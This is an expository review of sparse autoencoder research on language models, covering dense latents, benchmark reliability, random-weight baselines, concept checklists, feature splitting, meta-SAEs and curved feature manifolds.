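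Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents are an artifact of training. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, found the subspace its dense latents span, set that part of every activation to zero and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense ones formed as before. Training for longer didn't eliminate them either. So dense latents come from something in the activations, even if sparse training influences their form.

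Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens had a partner with nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions. A latent can't take negative values, so the SAE wastefully uses two of them to represent one quantity that can be positive or negative.

Sun and colleagues identified a purpose for many of the dense latents. Some track the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text, and others promote all tokens that begin with a certain letter. One pair at layer 25 tracks the model's uncertainty about the next token. Removing the pair's direction lowered the entropy of the predictions, but much less when they held the normalisation step fixed. The model therefore seems to use this direction to adjust its confidence through the normalisation.

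Other dense latents seem to change their meaning from one text to the next. One pair of latents separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues strengthened such latents and asked a language model, acting as a judge, which of the pair's topics the continuation resembled. For the pairs that steered best, the judge was undecided in 2–5% of cases when it saw examples from the same text, but in 53–80% when it saw examples from other texts. A single label for such a latent would be wrong most of the time, however well the latent reconstructs the activation.

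These latents belong to the reconstruction, so they are only indirect evidence about the error. They show that activations have dense structure, which takes up latents that sparse features could have used. Engels and colleagues had suggested giving SAEs a separate, non-sparse path for this structure, and Deng, Jin and colleagues built one in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* (2026). They added a linear bottleneck alongside the SAE that compresses each activation to 24 numbers and expands them again, with no sparsity constraint on those numbers. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, this cut the number of dense latents by up to 84%. At the same L0, the remaining latents also did better on tests of whether a few of them can identify a known property.

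Deng and colleagues call the part that the bottleneck absorbs a computational scaffold. They removed it from the model and compared the damage with that from removing other things:

| Removed from the activation | Effect |
|---|---|
| The scaffold | Prediction loss rises 7.5-fold |
| The first 24 principal components | Prediction loss rises 2.8-fold |
| The 787 sparse latents most aligned with the scaffold | Prediction loss rises 2.9-fold |
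| The scaffold, when classifying the topic of exam questions | Accuracy falls from 98.7% to chance |
| 2,048 latents related to the topic, in the same task | Accuracy barely changes |

The comparison with principal components is the most surprising, because removing the scaffold does far more harm than removing them, even though the two occupy nearly the same 24 directions. Two subspaces can be close by geometric measures and still differ in a few directions on which the model depends heavily. However, the loss figures are too extreme to show how much information the scaffold carries. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so uniform guessing gives a loss of 12.5 nats. A 7.5-fold rise from any normal starting loss exceeds that, so the model no longer works at all. The scaffold includes the outlier dimensions, where massive activations occur, and removing those can break a model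 without removing any information about the text.

The topic results are harder to explain this way. If a classifier loses all its accuracy without the scaffold but almost none without 2,048 topic-related latents, then the topic is easy to read from dense structure, and the individual sparse latents are mostly redundant for classifying it. Someone who searched the dictionary for the model's representation of topics would find many plausible latents and could wrongly conclude that the model depends on them.

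### Is any of it noise?

Gao and colleagues' suggestion that the error includes unstructured noise is the hardest to test. A transformer's activations are a fixed function of the text, so they are not random in the ordinary sense. Noise here would mean variation with no pattern a dictionary could learn, such as accumulated interference between thousands of overlapping features.

The SAE's failure to explain 59% of the nonlinear error is only weak evidence that the remainder is noise, because it could also be structure that an SAE fits poorly. Features arranged along a curve, for instance, would leave a patterned error that no small set of straight directions fits exactly. In the splice results, restoring the nonlinear error recovered about as much of the loss as its size would predict, which is evidence against its being noise that the model ignores. If later layers made no use of it, restoring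 it should have recovered almost nothing.

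## Testing whether a good score means the right features were found

Analysing the reconstruction error shows what kind of variance an SAE misses, but not whether its latents match features of the model. To check that, researchers need something to compare the latents with. They have built artificial activations from features they chose, randomised the SAE or the language model to see whether the scores fall, and listed concepts that the model certainly represents.

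### Synthetic data with known features

The synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues gave SAEs advantages that no real model offers. They drew 3,200 random directions $f_i$ in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\,c_i\,f_i$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 when feature $i$ is on and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is a random strength, usually near 1. On average, 20 features are on at once. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the number of true features and the average number on at once. For each true feature, the researchers measured the cosine similarity with the nearest decoder direction.

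In the simplest version, every feature has a 1 in 160 chance of being active. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. (Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries, so the first latents must also work without the rest.) For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents for every activation, which makes training less likely to settle on another decomposition.

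An SAE can explain that much variance with the wrong directions because 3,200 directions cover a 100-dimensional space fairly densely. For any given vector, the nearest of 3,200 random directions has a cosine of about 0.35 with it, so one latent can account for 12% of its squared length. If each further latent accounted for the same share of what was left, 20 latents would leave $0.88^{20}$, or 8%, unexplained. A real encoder can't search for directions one at a time, but a dictionary that contains none of the true features can clearly explain 67% of the variance.

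Real features probably differ greatly in how common they are, so the probabilities in the second version range from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. In this setting, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

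Frequent features dominate the score, since each feature contributes roughly in proportion to how often it is on. With probabilities spread over 4.3 powers of ten, the most frequent fraction $q$ of the features contributes about

$$1 - 10^{-4.3q}$$

of the variance. The top 8% therefore contribute about 55%, the top 43% almost 99%, and the rarer half less than 1%.

These shares show that designs can reach the same 71% in different ways. If TopK recovered roughly the most frequent 43% of features, missing features account for only one or two of the 29 points it left unexplained. The rest must come from imprecise directions or from an encoder that activates the wrong latents or gives them the wrong strengths. For the other three designs, the recovered features can supply at most about 55 points, so at least about 16 of the 71 come from latents that match no single feature.

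The test may be harder in one respect than recovering features from a real model, because it has a fifth as many active features as dimensions. On Gemma 2 2B, an SAE with an L0 of 160 activates 7% as many latents as the model has dimensions, though nobody knows how many features are active in the model itself. But the synthetic features are independent, and Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make recovery harder.

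They repeated the comparison on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with 16,384 features. Two thirds of these form hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be on only when a more general one is. TopK with 20 active latents explained 89.7% of the variance, and BatchTopK with 100 explained 89.1%. The average cosine similarity between true and learned features was 0.64 for TopK and 0.49 for BatchTopK.

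Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, got better matches on the same benchmark. The 35 SAEs in that experiment, which included BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka designs, had average cosines between 0.56 and 0.79. Chanin's measure is more lenient because it pairs each latent with one feature and ignores the features left over, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict.

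### Does better reconstruction improve anything else?

On real models, researchers rely on indirect measures. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, collected eight of them and applied them to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. Besides loss recovered, the measures include these:

- Automated interpretability: the accuracy with which a language model's description of a latent predicts where the latent is active, as in the comparison of linear and nonlinear error.
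- Sparse probing: the experimenter picks the few latents that best separate text with a known property, such as its language, and trains a simple classifier on those latents alone.
- RAVEL: the experimenter swaps latent values between, say, Paris and Tokyo, so that the model places Paris in Japan but still has its people speaking French. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at leaving the others alone.
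- SCR (spurious correlation removal) and TPP (targeted probe perturbation): the experimenter zeroes the latents linked to one concept and checks whether classifiers lose that concept while keeping others.

Methods without an SAE do better on several of these tasks, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing SAEs with one another.

Karvonen and colleagues found that, at equal sparsity, better reconstruction didn't reliably come with better scores on other measures. At L0 values between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed worse than TopK and BatchTopK but led on five of the eight measures: sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and feature absorption. Absorption occurs when a general latent fails to activate on cases where a more specific one activates instead. ReLU SAEs had the worst loss recovered, yet large ones with an L0 above 200 gave the best single-latent probing results. Enlarging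 the dictionary, however, generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability together.

SCR and TPP, two of the five measures on which Matryoshka led, have since done poorly in tests of whether they track SAE quality. Chanin used the 35 synthetic SAEs to check whether each measure ranks SAEs by how well they match the true features. The check included a perfect SAE, with the true directions in its decoder and the true strengths as its latent values. At its standard setting of 10 zeroed latents, SCR scored this SAE below 11 of the trained ones. With 500 zeroed latents, the rank correlation between SCR and the true match was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. TPP's correlation at its standard setting was −0.03. On Gemma 2 2B, with 500 latents zeroed, both scores fell during training, as if training made the SAEs worse.

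Sparse probing did much better, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for properties that depended at least partly on features the dictionary could capture. However, with 16 latents, nearly every SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, even though the SAEs' average match with the true features varied from 0.56 to 0.79. Because accuracy gets close to its maximum even for weaker matches, probing can reveal a bad dictionary but can't reliably distinguish a good one from a mediocre one.

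Without SCR and TPP, Matryoshka leads on only three measures. Karvonen and colleagues' conclusion doesn't depend on those two, since the ReLU result involves neither, and two other designs rank in opposite orders on loss recovered and absorption. But small differences on any of these measures call for caution. Chanin trained four variants of one Matryoshka design with three random seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that could be distinguished from chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. A team comparing small changes to a design will therefore get its clearest results from reconstruction scores, which reveal little about features.

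### SAEs with random parts

Another kind of test is to take an SAE that shouldn't have learned the right features and check whether its scores fall. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, keeping part of each one at or near its random starting values. In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions are fixed and the encoder learns as usual. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder directions are fixed, so the text that activates each latent is largely random. In the soft-frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

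The headline results look damaging, but they mix figures from different random baselines. The random baselines scored 0.79 on variance explained, against 0.85 for fully trained SAEs. The corresponding scores were 0.87 and 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 on probing with one latent, and 0.73 and 0.72 on RAVEL editing. The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK.

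| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. The SAE that scored 0.69 on probing explains only 57% of the variance and performs poorly on editing. Across three layers in two models, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 on probing and 20 on editing. Each version had only three runs, so the comparisons without a significant difference are weak evidence that the baselines are equally good.

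The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A cosine limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to its starting point. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting direction lying within the allowed range of a given feature is below $10^{-300}$. This rules out close alignment, but a cosine of 0.6 only just misses the usual threshold for a match, and in 2,304 dimensions it is about 30 times what chance would produce. Their results under tighter limits are more convincing. When directions had to keep a cosine of 0.95, turning could bring them only to about 0.31, yet editing still scored 0.68 and probing 0.64, although variance explained fell to 69%.

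The frozen decoder is a poor control for probing, because probing reads latent values, and those come from an encoder that was still trained. The frozen encoder is a fairer control. Random guessing scores 0.50. The trained SAE scores 22 points above that, and the frozen-encoder SAE, whose activation patterns are random, scores 14 points above it. With 73,728 latents, some will correlate with almost any property by luck. Automated interpretability separates the two SAEs more clearly, since only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

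Some of the ties in editing are uninformative. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.53. An edit with no effect would average about 0.5, because it would fail to change the chosen fact but leave all the others intact. These SAEs therefore tie because none of them can edit much at those layers. The soft-frozen result at layer 12, where the trained SAE scored 0.72, does challenge the measure.

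Ordinary training gives perhaps the best evidence against relying on variance explained. One JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance after only 5% of its training steps, when most of its decoder directions had barely moved from their random starting points. By the end of training, it explained 86%.

### Randomly initialised language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. In one kind of copy, they kept the trained embeddings (the starting vector for each token) and replaced all other weights with noise of the same mean and variance. As a control, they ran the trained models with a new random vector for every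 occurrence of a token.

For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents and then judged whether marked tokens in new passages activated them. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The scores for the two differed more in the smaller models. Variance explained was also often similar for the two.

Random weights can produce interpretable latents because they don't erase the identity of the token. Suppose a token's vector is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, where $z$ contains the strengths. Multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

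$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

which has the same sparse strengths and merely different directions. An SAE can find those directions even though the model has learned nothing. Transformers also contain nonlinear steps, but in small simulations Heap and colleagues found that random networks with such steps preserved the sparse structure and sometimes seemed to strengthen it.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference in kind between the latents of trained and random models when they measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models it stayed low, because most latents responded to one token or a handful. An average interpretability score doesn't show this difference, because a single-token description such as "the word *Tuesday*" is easy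 to write and to check.

### The SAEs or the measures?

The random-transformer result is mainly a problem for the interpretability metrics. A random transformer's activations contain the identity of the token, so an SAE with a latent for each token describes them correctly. But a high interpretability score isn't evidence that the model learned the feature. Heap and colleagues originally called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new title moves the emphasis to the metrics. They state that they aren't claiming SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models.

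Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a judgment on SAEs. But their synthetic experiment measures feature recovery directly, and three of the four designs failed it. Choosing TopK, which did better, isn't an obvious remedy because its advantage didn't carry over to Gemma 2 2B. There, the frozen versions of TopK came about as close to the trained version as the frozen versions of other designs did to theirs.

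Chanin's probing results partly support the measures, because among trained SAEs on synthetic data, a higher probing score usually meant a better match with the true features. This is compatible with the frozen baselines, since a measure can rank trained SAEs roughly correctly and still give a partly random one a high score. The margin over a baseline is therefore more informative than the score. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design, repeating the runs where possible, and checking the margin separately for each measure.

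When Chanin ran the standard one-latent probing test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, the scores varied enough that two single results would have to differ by 0.035 to be distinguishable. The gap between the headline scores of 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller than that. A newer version of the test uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and lowers the threshold to 0.004, so it would be better for comparing trained SAEs with frozen ones.

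### Checklists of known concepts

Researchers can use a checklist to look for particular features in a real model. Templeton and colleagues did this with their three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active latents on the last token. Claude then described what activates each latent, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept in the prompt. A description such as "mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman" didn't count, but "mid-20th-century physicists, especially Feynman" just did.

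This procedure found latents for about 60% of London's boroughs in the largest SAE. All three SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance, but larger dictionaries had latents for a larger share of concepts, partly because they contain latents with no counterpart in smaller ones.

Whether a concept had a latent depended heavily on how often it occurs. Templeton and colleagues tested 100–200 single-word names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted each name in text resembling the training data. Common concepts almost always had a latent and rare ones seldom did, with an S-shaped curve between them. The curves for the three SAEs nearly coincided once the researchers multiplied each frequency by the number of live latents, those active at least once in ten million tokens. A concept had an even chance of a latent at a frequency slightly below

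$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N_{live}}$$

The largest SAE had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was a little under one mention per 12 million tokens. The rule predicts that an SAE would need about a billion live latents, or 80 times as many, for a concept that occurs once per billion tokens. If the training data has to grow in proportion to the number of latents, as Templeton and colleagues suggest, compute grows with the square of that number, to roughly 7,000 times as much. The slower growth in data that Gao and colleagues estimated for GPT-4 would reduce this to about 1,500 times. Both figures assume that the share of dead latents stays constant, but it rose from 2% in the smallest SAE to 65% in the largest.

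The data can't show whether the relevant frequency is that in the language model's training text or in the SAE's, because the two were very similar. The narrow medical latents that O'Neill and colleagues found suggest that the SAE's training data matters.

A concept that fails the checklist may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. If the model represents some boroughs this way, they have no direction of their own for an SAE to find, and the missing 40% overstates what the dictionary lacks. The procedure can also miss a latent that isn't among the five most active, or accept one whose description is wrong. Running the same checklist on an SAE with a frozen encoder would show how many matches arise by chance.

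The percentage also depends on which concepts are on the list. A large SAE would probably have latents for nearly all national capitals and almost no villages. A checklist result is therefore most useful as a curve of coverage against concept frequency, which lets readers estimate the chance that the dictionary has a latent for an untested concept.

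## Feature splitting: what happens when the dictionary grows

When an SAE's dictionary grows, many of the added latents cover part of something that already had a latent, rather than the new concepts one might expect from Templeton and colleagues' checklists. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it makes the number of latents a poor guide to the number of features in the model.

### From one latent to three

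Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) first reported splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs of several sizes on the MLP of a one-layer transformer. One example is base64, a code that turns arbitrary data into strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64 text, the SAE with 4,096 had three, and the SAE with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third had no obvious meaning until Bricken and colleagues decoded the strings that activated it most strongly and found readable text.

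The split between letters and digits matches a difference in the model's predictions. The tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit rarely follows a digit token. Accordingly, the digit latent promotes digits much less than the letter latent does. Other splits also match differences in prediction. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose promotes words such as "denominator", while a narrower latent for "the" in machine-learning text promotes "dataset" and "classifier".

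Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE with unlimited latents would return an idealised set of "true features", and that a smaller dictionary summarises the whole set with less specific latents. If they are right, choosing the wrong dictionary size does little harm. But in their own maps, latents at one size could both split and merge to form those at the next, a messier structure than a tree in which broad latents branch into narrow ones.

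### Why training rewards splitting

Suppose every base64 activation contains $g + u$ for letters and $g - u$ for digits, where $g$ is a shared direction of length 1 and $u$ is perpendicular to it with length 0.5. The table compares three dictionaries for these activations.

| Decoder directions | Latents | Active per token | Squared error | Sum of latent values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g$ | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
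| $g$, $u$ and $-u$ | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1.50 |
| $g+u$ and $g-u$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.12 |

The split pair in the last row removes the error without activating any more latents. The dictionary in the middle row is arguably the best description, since it separates what all base64 text has in common from what varies, but it has a higher sparsity cost whether the penalty counts active latents or adds up their values. Training therefore favours the pair, which has no latent for base64 in general. (With feature absorption, a general latent does survive, but an unreliable one.)

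Splitting also competes with learning new features, and splitting a common feature can reduce error more than learning a rare one. If base64 makes up one token in 1,000, splitting its latent lowers the average squared error by 0.25/1,000, or 0.00025. A new latent for an unrelated feature of length 1 that occurs once in 10,000 tokens lowers it by only 0.0001.

The number of latents can grow even when there are no new features to learn. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active at a time, so a sparsity penalty favours them. With ten colours and ten shapes, the dictionary would grow from 20 latents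 to 100.

### Stitching a large SAE into a small one

To find out how many of the added latents carry new information, Leask and colleagues moved latents between SAEs, a method they call SAE stitching. They used eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and two Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 and 33,000 latents.

Because a reconstruction is a sum over latents, a latent from a larger SAE can be added to a smaller SAE's reconstruction as one more term. If the error falls, the latent supplies something that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the reconstruction now counts it twice. Testing every combination would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues sorted the larger SAE's latents by their highest cosine similarity with any decoder direction in the smaller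 SAE. Those below a threshold are "novel latents" and the rest are "reconstruction latents". On GPT-2, a threshold of 0.7 separated helpful additions from harmful ones fairly well, but on Gemma the threshold was 0.4.

They then turned a small SAE into a larger one in two stages. First, they added the novel latents one by one, which lowered the error and raised L0. Then they linked each reconstruction latent to all its close matches in the small SAE and swapped each linked group as a whole, which usually lowered L0.

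Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 (43%) had no close match in the 768-latent SAE. Differences between training runs are unlikely to explain most of this, since 94% of latents had a match between SAEs of the same size. Adding all of these novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its squared error by almost 10%, which is about half of the full 18% difference in error between the two SAEs. It is less clear how much the exchanges contribute. The main text reports that they reduced the error on average, but an appendix caption states that they generally increased it. Both could be true if most exchanges raise the error slightly and a few lower it a lot.

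One of the novel latents responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. On tokens that activate it, the smaller SAE's squared error is 3.29, against 2.70 on other tokens. The larger SAE's error also rises on those tokens, but by half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52. Averaging over all 657 novel latents gave a similar pattern. This is good evidence that smaller dictionaries are incomplete, because their errors are larger where the missing latents would have been active.

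A large dictionary isn't necessarily complete. Doubling the largest GPT-2 dictionaries from 49,152 to 98,304 latents still lowered the squared error by 6%. The 43% figure also depends on the threshold, and a latent below that threshold need not represent a separate feature.

### Taking a latent apart

Leask and colleagues also argue that the latents of larger SAEs are not atomic, meaning that they can be divided into smaller meaningful parts. To find these parts, they trained a "meta-SAE" on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a model's activations. The meta-SAE reconstructed the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE from 2,304 "meta-latents", using an average of four per direction, and explained 55% of the directions' variance.

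The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

Leask and colleagues tested the decompositions by giving GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's parts and asking it to pick the latent from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Using random latents as the four wrong options made the test easier, since knowing only the broad topic, such as science or sport, would often be enough. The correct latent had also been among the examples used to write the descriptions of its parts.

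The 55% is far above chance. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the best four of 2,304 random directions would account for about 5% of a random vector's squared length. So the decoder directions share components, but there are two possible explanations.

On the first explanation, the model represents "German", "physicist" and "famous" separately, and all three are active on Einstein's name. The SAE merges them into one latent to keep L0 low, as it would merge "blue" and "square". On the second, the model has a separate feature for Einstein whose direction lies close to those of related features. Bricken and colleagues expected such clustering because features that affect predictions in similar ways should have similar directions. Suppose each latent has 55% of its squared length in components it shares with others and 45% in a direction of its own. A meta-SAE with one meta-latent for about every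 21 decoder directions would learn the shared components and leave out the rest. It would explain 55% of the variance and produce a readable list of parts whichever explanation is correct.

Two further results favour the first explanation. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest decoder direction from an ordinary SAE of similar size and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse. The parts therefore also appear as directions in the model's activations and are not just convenient averages of decoder directions. Editing the parts can also have separate effects. In an informal experiment on GPT-2, swapping some parts of the Tokyo latent for parts of the Paris latent changed the city's language to French and its currency to the euro but left its geography unchanged. However, the experimenters found the working edits by trying every combination,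 many of which failed, and one part that helped move Tokyo to France appeared to represent words ending in "-us".

EleutherAI infers from such decompositions that the features SAEs learn can be somewhat arbitrary. That inference is reasonable if "atomic" means sharing no components with other directions, since few latents would meet that definition. If "atomic" means that the model treats the feature as a single unit, a meta-SAE can't determine whether a latent is atomic, particularly one that leaves 45% of the variance unexplained. A latent for Einstein may also be more useful than a list of his attributes.

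Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, tried to stop latents from sharing components by training an SAE and a small meta-SAE together and penalising the SAE when the meta-SAE could easily rebuild its decoder directions. On GPT-2 large, this reduced the average correlation between latents' activity by 7.5% and improved automated interpretability scores by 7.6%. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary SAE. Shared components therefore seem to make latents somewhat harder to interpret, though these figures come from one selected configuration at one layer.

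### Curved families of features

Splitting features into narrower latents and combining several features into one both assume a finest level of detail, which some properties may not have. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) collected activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B on prompts that varied only one property, such as the day of the week. The days formed a circle, years a helix, and temperatures a line. Moving an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday smoothly changed the probabilities of the two days, so the model uses the positions between days on the circle as well as the seven days themselves. Researchers call such a shape a feature manifold.

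An SAE can represent a circle with a few latents that span the circle's plane and whose values give a point's position, or with many latents around the circle, each responding to one arc. Bhalla and colleagues call the second arrangement tiling.

Take a circle of radius 1 with $n$ latents evenly spaced around it, and let only the nearest one be active. If a point is at an angle $\theta$ from that latent's direction, the best value for the latent is $\cos\theta$ and the squared error is $\sin^2\theta$. With four latents, no point is more than 45 degrees from the nearest direction, so the worst error is 0.50. With eight, the limit is 22.5 degrees and the worst error is 0.15. Averaging over the whole circle gives

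$$\text{error}(n) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{4\pi/n}$$

The variance of the points is 1, so this is also the FVU. The table adds a penalty of 0.1 for each active latent.

| Latents on the circle | Active at once | Average squared error | Error plus penalty | Cosine between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.182 | 0.282 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.71 |
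| 24 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.106 | 0.97 |

Four latents can reconstruct the circle exactly if two can be active at once, but eight latents used one at a time have a lower loss, and 24 have a lower loss still. If the four-latent dictionary can switch between one and two active latents from point to point, its loss falls to 0.173, which is still higher than the loss with eight. The model has a single circle in every case, but someone counting latents could report 4, 8 or 24 features. With seven latents, they could plausibly label each one with a day of the week.

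This also affects stitching. If a small SAE has three latents on a circle and a larger one has six, the three extra latents can each lie 60 degrees from their nearest match in the small SAE. That is a cosine similarity of 0.5, so at a threshold of 0.7 they count as novel, although the small SAE already represents the circle.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five SAE designs on the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and analysed the SAEs that explained about 85% of the variance or more. For each family of features, they picked the most useful latents one at a time and measured how well the selection rebuilt the family. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the family occupies. Some excess is unavoidable because latents can't be negative, so even a flat circle, which occupies two dimensions, needs at least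 three latents. But the SAEs mostly used a larger, partly redundant set, which the researchers call dilution. In the family of calendar years, for example, some latents responded to the last digit, and so were active for every tenth year, while others responded to the decade.

Allowing more latents to be active at once can also cause feature splitting. In a synthetic test with 48 known shapes, four of them present in each activation, Bhalla and colleagues kept the dictionary at 512 latents and varied only how many could be active. The SAEs represented the shapes most compactly with about four active latents. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared latents, and with more, redundant latents covered the same shape.

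Studying a whole family requires finding all of its latents. Decoder cosines are a poor way to do this because latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. In a small test with three latents from each of three families, grouping latents that are active together worked much better.

### Could one family take up most of the dictionary?

If an SAE can keep lowering its loss by tiling a common family more finely, adding latents may hardly help it find rare features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat this as a budgeting problem. Feature $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$, and giving it $n_i$ latents leaves a loss of $L_i(n_i)$ whenever it occurs. An ideal SAE with $N$ latents would minimise

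$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Suppose a feature's frequency falls with its rank $i$ as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on each feature falls with the number of latents $n$ assigned to it as $n^{-\beta}$. When $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, adding latents to one feature soon stops being worthwhile, and the number of features found grows in proportion to the total number of latents, $N$. When $\beta$ is smaller, the number found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, so a growing share of the latents goes to features that already have some. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold on which loss fell slowly, and all the others needed one latent each. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because the remaining latents went to the manifold.

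A circle is unlikely to cause this, since doubling the latents cuts the reconstruction error to about a quarter, and adding more soon makes little difference. Shapes with more dimensions are a bigger risk because halving the distance between latents on a $k$-dimensional surface takes $2^k$ times as many latents. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on the surfaces of high-dimensional spheres, some could use at least 10,000 latents before the loss levelled off, with $\beta$ around 0.05.

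When the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they would if features can be strong or weak, the loss instead levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. This is probably because an encoder with fixed thresholds can't separate angle from strength. A point of length 2 that is 60 degrees from a latent's direction gives that latent the same input as a point of length 1 directly on it. Michaud and colleagues consider this result the strongest argument against the pathological case, but they tested only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. TopK SAEs compare latents with one another, so a point's strength doesn't affect which direction is nearest, and they could conceivably still tile.

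The evidence from real models is limited. In Gemma Scope SAEs for one layer, Michaud and colleagues found few latents that were nearly parallel to another. In one SAE they inspected more closely, the nearest neighbours of such latents were dead, so these pairs weren't tiling anything. This makes very fine tiling of low-dimensional families unlikely at that layer. The search would miss coarser tilings, though, because a circle needs more than two dozen latents before neighbours have a cosine above 0.97.

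Estimates of $\alpha$ are also uncertain. The frequencies of Gemma Scope latents fall with rank as a power law with exponents of 0.57 to 0.74, which Michaud and colleagues take to imply an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is $1+\alpha$, which would make $\alpha$ negative and the problem harmless. They leave open whether the problem affects real SAEs, and latent frequencies can't be used to settle the question because splitting and tiling change those frequencies too.

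### Choosing a dictionary size

Since no size gives the correct set of features, Leask and colleagues recommend trying several and choosing the one that suits the task. In their tests, when they used one latent to predict a known property, the effect of dictionary size on accuracy differed across eight datasets. On a concept-removal test (TPP), scores tended to fall as dictionaries grew, but Chanin later found that TPP did not track SAE quality.

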